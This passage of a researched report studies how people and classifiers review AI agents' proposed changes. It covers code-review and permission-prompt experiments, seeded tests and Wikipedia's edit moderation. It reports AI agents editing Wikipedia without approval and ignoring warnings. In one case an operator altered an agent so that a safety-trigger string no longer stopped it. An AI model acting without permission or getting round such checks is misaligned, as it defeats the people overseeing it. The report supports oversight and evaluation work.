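| Failing to control who has access | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer has to understand. Someone who knows that a function is dangerous can object to it after reading one line. A reviewer must follow memory through much more code to see that a program uses it after releasing it, and most of that code may not appear in the diff. Some input errors show up only when the program runs. The unchecked number in the 2021 experiment is one of these harder errors to spot.

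The table probably exaggerates the difference between the defects reviewers caught and those that escaped. The researchers found the caught defects by searching comments for 105 words, including "race" and the names of several dangerous functions, which favours defects with a recognisable name. They found the escaped defects through the project's bug tracker, where a dangerous function that never caused trouble might not appear.

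In the same study, reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories, and more likely to catch one when the review took longer or when the author and reviewer had often worked together. Surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a defect. Practice may have made them hasty, or they may have received the hardest changes, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

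The finding about directories matters for agents because they can change dozens of files as easily as one. Large edits caused the same difficulty in the Microsoft tests of document editing.

### Do people review AI-written code more carefully?

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 per cent said they demand more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. Nineteen per cent said they would withhold approval from a person's pull request while they still had some doubt about it, compared with 44 per cent for an AI-written one.

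Experiments give less reason for confidence. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a small code revision. Some revisions were incorrect, and the researchers varied whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no detectable effect on what developers accepted, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

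*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short programs. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60 per cent where the code was more complex. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length whether or not the code was labelled, which the researchers take as a sign that they read the labelled parts no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped participants find faults.

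A label saying who wrote the code can also change a reviewer's preference. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 people, mostly master's students, chose between two repairs for a security fault. AI models had written both repairs, and both passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human repair. Such distrust of AI-written code could lead reviewers to reject good changes without helping them find faults.

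Warnings may also work less well when an AI has recommended the mistake. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, the same outdated method that Braz and colleagues had planted. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' reliance on the advice. These people were writing code rather than reviewing it, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. But an agent's proposal often comes with a confident explanation, which the reviewers in the Braz experiments did not have.

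None of these experiments measured what share of planted faults people catch in a full pull request written by a current agent. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still listed controlled studies of automation bias in reviewing such pull requests as future work.

Outcomes after merging are easier to observe. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in Python projects and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Bug fixes followed AI-labelled pull requests a little more often than they followed other pull requests, but so did new features, which suggests that the developers who opened the AI-labelled ones were busier.

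These results are reassuring about the code that projects accept, but they do not show what share of faults reviewers catch. The accepted code could be good because reviewers stopped many faulty proposals, or because the agents' proposals contained few faults to begin with, in which case a reviewer who approved everything would have done just as well. An organisation can find out which is true of its own reviews only by running a seeded test, in which known faults are planted in proposals, or by closely examining a sample of proposals.

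### What review does besides finding faults

Agarwal and colleagues list the other established purposes of code review as transferring knowledge, introducing newcomers to a project, keeping a team aware of what is changing, and governance. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong still learns how the new code works and may be able to repair it when its author is away. An author whose change is rejected with an explanation learns what to do differently.

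Part of this benefit disappears when an agent writes the change. When a reviewer tells an agent to fix a fault, no junior colleague learns from the comment, and the lesson carries over to the agent's next session only if somebody stores it. If the only human reviewer is the person who invoked the agent, no second person learns about the change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29 per cent of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 15 per cent for one written by a person.

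Even the one person involved may not understand what they have approved. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, development of it stops until they can. The proposal is for laboratories that build advanced AI, and Bodkin and colleagues know of none that has adopted such a rule.

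The same loss can affect other shared records. A support manager who reads every proposed change to the refund policy knows what the policy is when a customer calls. If the manager approves the changes unread, the knowledge base may be correct even though nobody in the department knows what it contains.

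## Why do reviewers approve without checking, and how can anyone tell?

The participants in the code-review experiments knew they were supposed to examine code. Someone working with a coding agent usually has something else to finish when the agent asks for permission, and may not read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people in this position stop a dangerous command.

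Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

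Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The company also tried the same commands on the classifier behind "auto mode", in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), and its block rate did not change with session length.

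### Test conditions and real work

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval could not harm them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 82.2 per cent said they were more willing to grant one in an isolated environment. Some testers may have noticed the command and approved it because it could not harm them. The catch rate on real projects could therefore be higher.

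Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was.

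The fall from 17 to 5 per cent also has more than one possible explanation, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and so the two figures come from different people. For example, if the swap came after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include the fastest clickers, who might have been careless from the start.

The testers judged single commands, not edits, which is a more important limit for shared records. The classifier's score is also weak evidence about edits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can change files inside the project folder without a check by the classifier, because the user can review those changes later.

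The company was also promoting the product it was reporting on, and it did not say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions and missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

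People catch much more under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants had to approve or deny every action an agent would take in an imagined day. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's goals and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. Approval varied widely between actions, with 20.6 per cent of participants letting the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling and 88.2 per cent letting it call the airport to confirm a flight.

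These participants only had to supervise, and they read descriptions in plain language. Seven of their 18 decisions concerned an action that went too far. The testers in the Claude Code experiment had coding work to do, read technical commands and saw one dangerous request in a whole session. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. But Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not automatically approve everything an agent shows them.

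A plan is easier for users to engage with than a command because it is written in ordinary language and describes how to do the job, which they probably have an opinion about. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little, because the agent has not yet done the work. Refusing a command interrupts work already under way, and may leave it unclear whether the agent should find another route or drop the idea. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify which they want.

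The gap does not prove that people examine plans more carefully. Plans probably need changes far more often than commands are dangerous, so an equally careful user would reject more plans. Some rejections may be requests for a small revision. The figures also leave out how many bad plans users accepted.

Proposed changes to a shared record can resemble either prompts or plans. Reviewing forty price changes in a row is much like answering prompts. A rewritten refund policy is more like a plan, because the reviewer can disagree with it without looking anything up.

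### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to study how people respond to computer security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

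The change affects behaviour as well. In a field experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), users heeded permission warnings much less after three weeks, though warnings that changed their appearance lost their effect more slowly. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to ordinary notifications can also carry over to security warnings, so that people pay less attention to the warnings unless they look different or require a different action.

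In the survey of coding-agent users by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Asked how they handled requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. These answers are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers may be lower. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

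A queue that shows every proposal in the same layout, with the same approve button, encourages reviewers to approve out of habit. If a changed bank account number looks just like a corrected spelling, the reviewer may treat it the same way. A distinctive layout for risky changes could make the reviewer stop and read, but it would not help them verify that the account number is right.

### Automation bias

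A reviewer can read every word of a proposal and still fail to check it, because the machine that wrote it is usually right. In the classic experiment on automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it more often than students who had no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

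Changing how the screen looks would not help a reviewer who reads the new desk price and accepts it without opening the price list. The agent's explanation may be part of the problem, because it gives the reviewer a reason not to check further.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem when designing its classifier. It removes the agent's own messages from the input so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. In tests, the classifier did worse at spotting overreach when its input included the agent's messages and tool outputs. People may not respond as a model does, but a review screen could similarly show the change and its source before the agent's explanation.

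### Rare errors

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched for targets in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long run of pictures without targets leads people to give up each search sooner.

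Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suggested instead that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They let ten of their 20 participants correct the previous answer. The other ten missed 10 per cent of common targets and 31 per cent of rare ones. Those who could correct themselves missed 4 per cent of common targets and 10 per cent of rare ones, a difference that could have been chance. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained missed tumours, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

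Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, then tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old breast scans, 50 of them with known cancers, into the normal workload of 14 specialists. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the workload showed a cancer. The specialists missed 30 per cent of the known cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed a cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

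The specialists knew that the later session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Still, they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were waiting for results. A hasty key press is also unlikely to explain a decision that takes a specialist half a minute or more. Other possible causes include drifting attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to it.

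How often each kind of error appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds wrong prices may likewise overlook a forged bank account, which might turn up once in several years. One recent find may not restore attention for long, since CREST's *detecting rare targets* reports that long experience shapes people's expectations more than the last few cases do.

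If the 2005 figures applied to proposals, a better agent's reviewer would miss a larger share of the bad proposals, but fewer errors would enter the record. If half of all proposals were bad and the reviewer missed 7 per cent of those, 3.5 per cent of all proposals would put an error into the record. If 1 per cent were bad and the reviewer missed 30 per cent of those, 0.3 per cent would.

A reviewer has to open another document to catch a wrong price, whereas a radiologist can look for a tumour on the scan itself. The reviewer may reasonably decide that the check is not worth the time. If each check takes five minutes and one proposal in 100 is bad, a reviewer who checks everything spends more than eight hours, on average, to find one error.

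An AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) showed the same tendency. It examined financial drafts, some with a planted wrong figure, and could look up lines in the companies' statements. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common. It caught about a third of the planted errors with only one lookup and all of them with nine, so it missed errors because it had not looked up the figures.

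### Relying on a second checker

A reviewer may also check less because someone else will check too. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 per cent of bad proposals would together catch 96 per cent. If each relies on the other and catches only 50 per cent, they catch 75 per cent, fewer than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not. The lack of improvement in the second study does not prove that the searchers relied on each other, since both may have found the same targets difficult.

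The Claude Code experiment shows this kind of overlap. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, but they refused only 6. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. The testers mostly refused commands that the classifier would have blocked anyway. They were not relying on the classifier, because they did not know about it.

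### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. The experiment supports that conclusion, but the approval rate alone does not. As before, let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, so that

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*).

Suppose 3 per cent of proposals are bad. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who catches as little as the testers did.

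| | Perfect reviewer | Nearly blind reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (*c*) | 100% | 13.6% |
| False rejection rate (*f*) | 0% | 2.7% |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Bad share of accepted changes | 0% | 2.7% |

Without review, 3 per cent of changes to the record would be bad, and the second reviewer barely lowers that share. A high approval rate is just as hard to interpret when it comes from the boards that approve software changes in large organisations.

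An approval rate becomes more informative if someone knows roughly how many proposals are bad. A reviewer cannot catch more bad proposals than the total number they reject. If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, the catch rate *c* therefore has an upper limit:

*c* ≤ (1 − approval rate) / *b*.

If 10 per cent of proposals are bad and a reviewer approves 97 per cent of all proposals, the reviewer catches at most 30 per cent of the bad ones. An organisation can estimate *b*, the share of proposals that are bad, by having an expert check a random sample of proposals against their sources before the usual reviewer sees them.

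Activity logs can also reveal a missing check. A reviewer who approved the new desk price without opening the price list did not verify it, unless they already knew the price from somewhere else. Opening the list doesn't prove that they verified the price, because they could have misread it.

### Seeded tests

Airports measure the catch rate by testing screeners during their ordinary work. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar rule for US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients'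 samples.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, tests the volunteers who review its posts by mixing audits into the review queue. These look like ordinary items but have a known correct decision. A volunteer who gets one wrong finds out immediately, and repeated failures bring a temporary suspension from reviewing. Some audits are good posts, so nobody can pass by rejecting everything.

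An organisation could build seeds for a knowledge base from errors that staff once had to revert. The seeds should vary in difficulty. A desk priced at €37.90 tests whether the reviewer looks at the number, while a plausible price from the wrong country tests whether they open the source. One overall catch rate would hide the difference between easy and hard seeds, which can be large. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, the catch rates for the SQL injection and the unchecked number were far apart. The software must also keep an approved seed out of the live record. Evans and colleagues blocked their test scans from producing any official report, and suggest that hospitals could use the method as a routine audit.

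Few organisations that depend on reviewing AI agents' work publish tests of whether their own staff catch planted flaws. Pistillo and colleagues say that AI companies have planted failures in agents' work to test their automated monitors, but that none has published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors. They want the companies to report what share of planted flawed proposals their decision-makers reject.

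Seeds can also improve reviewing. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a target. The students found more of these targets in a round that added 50 extra pictures with feedback after each answer. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets made targets seem more common and drew attention to shapes like theirs. When there were two kinds of target, students improved mainly on the kind that appeared more often in the extra pictures. Seeds with wrong prices might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a forged bank account.

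Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each case.

The improvement also makes the measurement harder to trust, since frequent seeds may raise the catch rate they are meant to measure. Evans and colleagues limited this problem by adding their scans slowly, so that the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably still overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

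### How many seeds a test needs

Ten seeded errors are enough to expose severe rubber-stamping. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of catching fewer than five of them, and one with a true catch rate of 13.6 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of catching five or more.

Estimating the rate itself takes more. For a catch rate *c* and *n* seeds, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

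1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*).

About 100 seeds are enough to estimate any catch rate to within 10 percentage points. The margin of error is widest when the catch rate is 50 per cent, where it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or 9.8 points.

| Seeds | Margin if the catch rate is 50% | Margin if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

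A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. A reviewer who misses 14 per cent of bad proposals still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 20 bad proposals planted in a test.

Collecting 100 results can take a long time when seeds are rare. At one seed for every 50 real proposals, a team needs 5,000 proposals, which is almost a year's work at 100 a week. It can get there sooner by combining its reviewers' results, as Evans and colleagues did with the 14 radiologists, who saw about eight test scans each. But the combined figure describes the whole team, so the results of a few careful reviewers can hide a colleague who approves everything. Separate estimates for easy and difficult errors would need about 100 seeds of each kind.

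## What has Wikipedia learned about reviewing edits before or after they appear?

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and the new text usually goes live at once. Volunteers check it afterwards and revert it if it is bad. Some language editions instead hold newcomers' edits until a trusted volunteer approves them. Researchers have compared these editions before and after they adopted this rule, which gives unusually direct evidence about when to review a change. Since early 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers have also had to deal with AI agents whose operators never asked for permission to edit.

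### Publishing first and reverting later

Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so any editor can restore an earlier one. On English Wikipedia, software helps editors find vandalism. ClueBot, introduced in 2007, used simple rules. Its 2010 successor, ClueBot NG, uses a neural network that learns to recognize vandalism from examples. Smaller editions often lack the volunteers to build and test such tools.

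Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, describe the benefits and drawbacks of reviewing edits after they appear. Contributors see their work appear immediately, which encourages them to continue, and other people can build on it straight away. However, readers see every bad edit for at least a short time, and Tran and colleagues add that vandalism and hoaxes that get past the first checks often go unnoticed for long periods.

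A hoax can last because it looks like an ordinary article. Any reader can spot an insult inserted into a biography, and a program can learn to recognise one. But if someone invents a battle and describes it in an encyclopedic tone, with references to real-sounding books, finding the error requires checking the sources, as with the wrong desk price.

### How FlaggedRevs holds edits back

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and its German counterpart developed software called Flagged Revisions, or FlaggedRevs, to keep readers from seeing bad edits. It amounts to a propose-only permission for people the community doesn't yet trust. When a newcomer or someone without an account edits an article, the edit waits in a queue while readers continue to see the last approved version. A volunteer with review rights checks the edit for vandalism and obvious mistakes, then approves it, reverts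 it, or corrects it and publishes the result.

Edits by trusted users skip the review queue. Each edition sets its own threshold for trust. On German Wikipedia, the software automatically marks an account as trusted after at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments. People who edit without an account never become trusted.

### What happened in 17 editions

Tran and colleagues studied 17 of the 24 editions that had adopted FlaggedRevs, including the German, Russian, Polish, Arabic and Indonesian ones. They left out editions that had too few edits or lacked the necessary records. For each edition, they took monthly figures from the 12 months before adoption and the 12 months after, and fitted a model of this form:

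outcome = the edition's own trend + *β*₁ × *on* + *β*₂ × *on* × month

Here *on* is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards, so *β*₁ is the jump when the system starts and *β*₂ is any later change in the trend. No change in trend was statistically significant. The table gives the jumps, measured in standard deviations of each edition's monthly figures.

| Who made the edits | Reverted edits that readers could see | All reverted edits | Share of edits reverted | Number of edits |
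|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without an account | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.63 |
| New account holders, first edits | −1.76 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Returning account holders | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

The first column shows that the system achieved its main purpose, as far fewer bad edits by newcomers and people without accounts reached readers. There was no clear change for returning account holders, most of whose edits skipped the queue.

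A fall of 1.78 standard deviations doesn't show what percentage of bad edits disappeared from view. If a monthly count drops from one steady level to another halfway through the period, the drop equals about two standard deviations, whether it is from 100 to 50 or from 100 to 5. The fall of 1.78 is therefore close to what a single, sudden drop at the moment of adoption would produce.

The other columns show little change. The share of edits that volunteers reverted stayed about the same, so there is no clear sign that holding edits back led people to submit better ones or made reviewers stricter. Reviewers seem to have rejected much the same edits as they used to, but before readers saw them.

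Edits by people without accounts did fall, by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because they ran many tests and say the result does not meet the stricter threshold they set for that reason. But the p-value they report, 0.003, is below their threshold of 0.00625, so the evidence looks somewhat stronger than they suggest. The drop would also explain why volunteers reverted fewer of these people's edits in total.

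Opponents of FlaggedRevs feared that it would drive newcomers away. Tran and colleagues checked whether new editors came back for another session within 60 days. Before FlaggedRevs, about 67 per cent of registered newcomers whose first edit was never published came back, and the system reduced this rate by about 2 per cent. The analysis covered almost two million editors, so even this small effect was statistically significant.

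The effects on whole editions are less certain. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a jump of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also gave every edition equal weight, so the edition in Interlingua, a constructed language, counted as much as the German one.

The study used reverts to identify bad edits, so the 1.27 figure covers only damage that volunteers recognised. A hoax that a reviewer approved and nobody removed would count as a good edit.

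### Why German Wikipedia could keep up

German Wikipedia has enough reviewers for its edits. In 2022, it had 19,994 users with review rights, and edits by people without accounts waited a median of two hours. Volunteers accepted or rejected nearly all held edits within a day. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 users with review rights, about an eighth as many, but its median wait was more than 13 days, over 150 times as long. When edits arrive faster than volunteers can check them, the wait keeps growing, so a modest shortage of reviewers can cause a very long delay.

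Whether holding edits is worthwhile depends largely on the length of the wait. Suppose 10 of every 100 edits are bad and, without FlaggedRevs, volunteers would revert each bad edit after an hour. Readers would then see bad text for 10 hours in total. If the edition instead holds all 100 edits for two hours, readers see none of the bad text but wait two hours for each of the 90 good edits, or 180 hours in total. Holding edits is then worthwhile if an hour of vandalism does at least 18 times as much harm as an hour's delay to a good edit. With a wait of 13 days, the total delay is 28,080 hours, and vandalism would have to be about 2,800 times as harmful.

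German Wikipedia was the first edition to use FlaggedRevs, in 2008. After a year's trial, its editors voted to keep the system by 905 to 362, with 33 abstentions, according to *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024). Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted every edition to adopt it, and by the paper's count 25 eventually did.

Support then declined. For their 2024 study, Tran and colleagues read archived discussions from several Wikipedia editions and interviewed seven administrators and moderators. Many editors still worried that the system would harm the growth of their communities, although the earlier study had found little sign of this. Tran and colleagues conclude that a system can perform well by its own measures and still conflict with a community's norms. Wikipedia calls itself "the free encyclopedia that anyone can edit", and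 asking newcomers to wait for permission visibly departs from that principle.

Reviewers also complained that the screen was not designed for checking edits as they came in, and the software did not tell contributors whether a reviewer had accepted or rejected their work. Each edition could adjust many settings, which made the system laborious to set up and maintain. In 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing it on more wikis. English Wikipedia never adopted the full system and uses a version called Pending Changes on a much smaller scale.

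### Approval for bots

Wikipedia has allowed bots, programs that make edits automatically, since 2002. Operators must get approval before running them and supervise them afterwards. An approved bot can edit directly, so the community reviews the program in advance instead of reviewing each edit. Bots have corrected common misspellings and turned census data into short articles about American towns. One called Lsjbot had created a million brief articles by 2013.

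This arrangement suits a program that does one repetitive task. If a bot turns the first 50 rows of a census table into correct articles, it will probably handle the next 5,000 correctly. An AI agent that chooses its own topics and sources is harder to approve this way, because 50 good edits about space objects are weak evidence of how well it will summarise a medical dispute.

### The TomWikiAssist account

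In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia without approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account belonged to an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, the same software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The agent edited articles on AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it said the new articles included Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight.

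Volunteers look at every new article on English Wikipedia, and on 6 March they flagged the agent's work as AI-generated. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI agent and promised to verify everything it added. Another editor blocked the account. International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the block was for creating articles without approval.

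The volunteers acted quickly, but they had recognised the style of the writing, not a factual error. The Wikipedian calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. The case doesn't show whether reviewers would have caught a false statement in the article. It also involved new articles, which get a dedicated check, whereas a small change to an existing article is checked only if somebody happens to look at it.

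Wikipedia already had a rule against "bot-like editing", but it was written for fast, high-volume programs, and TomWikiAssist edited at about the pace of a person. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was changing a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It edited through home internet connections, so it looked like an ordinary user. Editors blocked that account as well.

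The editors also tried to stop TomWikiAssist with a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. The agent stopped posting the first time but not the second, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed its code in between. Like an instruction in a prompt, the string worked only as long as the operator let it affect the agent. The block on the account kept working because Wikipedia's servers enforced it.

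After the block, the agent published blog posts complaining about the editors who had questioned it. Gizmodo reports that the agent's operator, who considered the block an overreaction, said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the posts are poor evidence of how an agent behaves unprompted.

### The guideline on language models

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline on text from language models. The earlier guideline had prohibited only using them to generate new articles from scratch. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and they overwhelmingly supported the change (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

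Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and may adopt some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules. The wording soon became narrower. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published a week after the guideline was adopted, quotes a version that permits only "basic copyedits".

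The first exception is a propose-only rule with the author as the reviewer. Nobody else has to approve the text before it goes live, so there is no segregation of duties. But unlike an editor who pastes in a paragraph the model wrote, the author knows what the text was supposed to mean and which sources it relied on. The author is therefore well placed to notice the fault the guideline warns about, in which a model goes beyond the request and changes the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it.

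Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* draws on the work of people who learn to edit through the organisation's programmes. Wiki Education advises against pasting AI-generated text into Wikipedia because the cited sources often do not support the text.

Some editors doubt that authors carry out the required review. The Slop quotes one who believed that almost nobody reviews generated text well enough, although most people think they do. This is only an impression, but it fits the experiments on automation bias. The Slop also reports an opponent's argument that the guideline rewards people for lying about their use of AI. TomWikiAssist's case gives this argument some support, because the agent's disclosure made it easier to block. Under the guideline, editors need more than stylistic evidence to impose sanctions, because some people naturally write like a language model.

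Software now catches some of this text earlier. In December 2025 English Wikipedia added an automatic filter for possible AI-generated text, and in September 2026 it added another for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Since 24 September a separate tool has warned editors who paste text that still contains a chatbot's hidden metadata. Editors see the warning before they publish, and it takes no reviewer's time. The tool is meant to catch careless pasting, though, and an agent that edits through a programming interface would probably never trigger it.

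### Removing edits without checking each one

A volunteer can need many minutes to check a paragraph that took seconds to generate. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who adds hundreds of generated passages breaks that contract even if many of them are accurate.

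Since July 2026, English Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content has let volunteers revert a whole series of edits without reviewing each one. They may do this only if the person who made the edits has been blocked for AI use, has become inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or if editors have reached a consensus on a noticeboard. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that were very likely AI-generated.

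A volunteer can propose deleting an article that has only one significant contributor. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the article. Any editor can restore removed text, but must first review the text and its sources and take responsibility for both.

Suppose an account has added 300 passages and each takes ten minutes to check. Volunteers would need 50 hours to check them all, and the bad ones would stay live in the meantime. With presumptive removal, the passages are removed first, and people check only those they want to restore. This resembles a propose-only permission applied after the edits have already appeared.

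This method also removes sound edits. If 240 of the 300 passages were sound and editors restore only 50 of them, the encyclopedia loses 190 good passages. No one has published figures on how many sound edits volunteers have removed this way or how many they have restored. A company could use the same method when it discovers that an agent has used the wrong price list for a month, provided its software records which edits the agent made.

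### Alerts instead of edits

In *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, from June 2026, Wales suggested that agents could play a smaller role by alerting editors to niche news that the community would otherwise miss. He said of direct editing, "you can’t really trust it enough". Wales does not set Wikipedia's rules alone, but his view fits the guideline.

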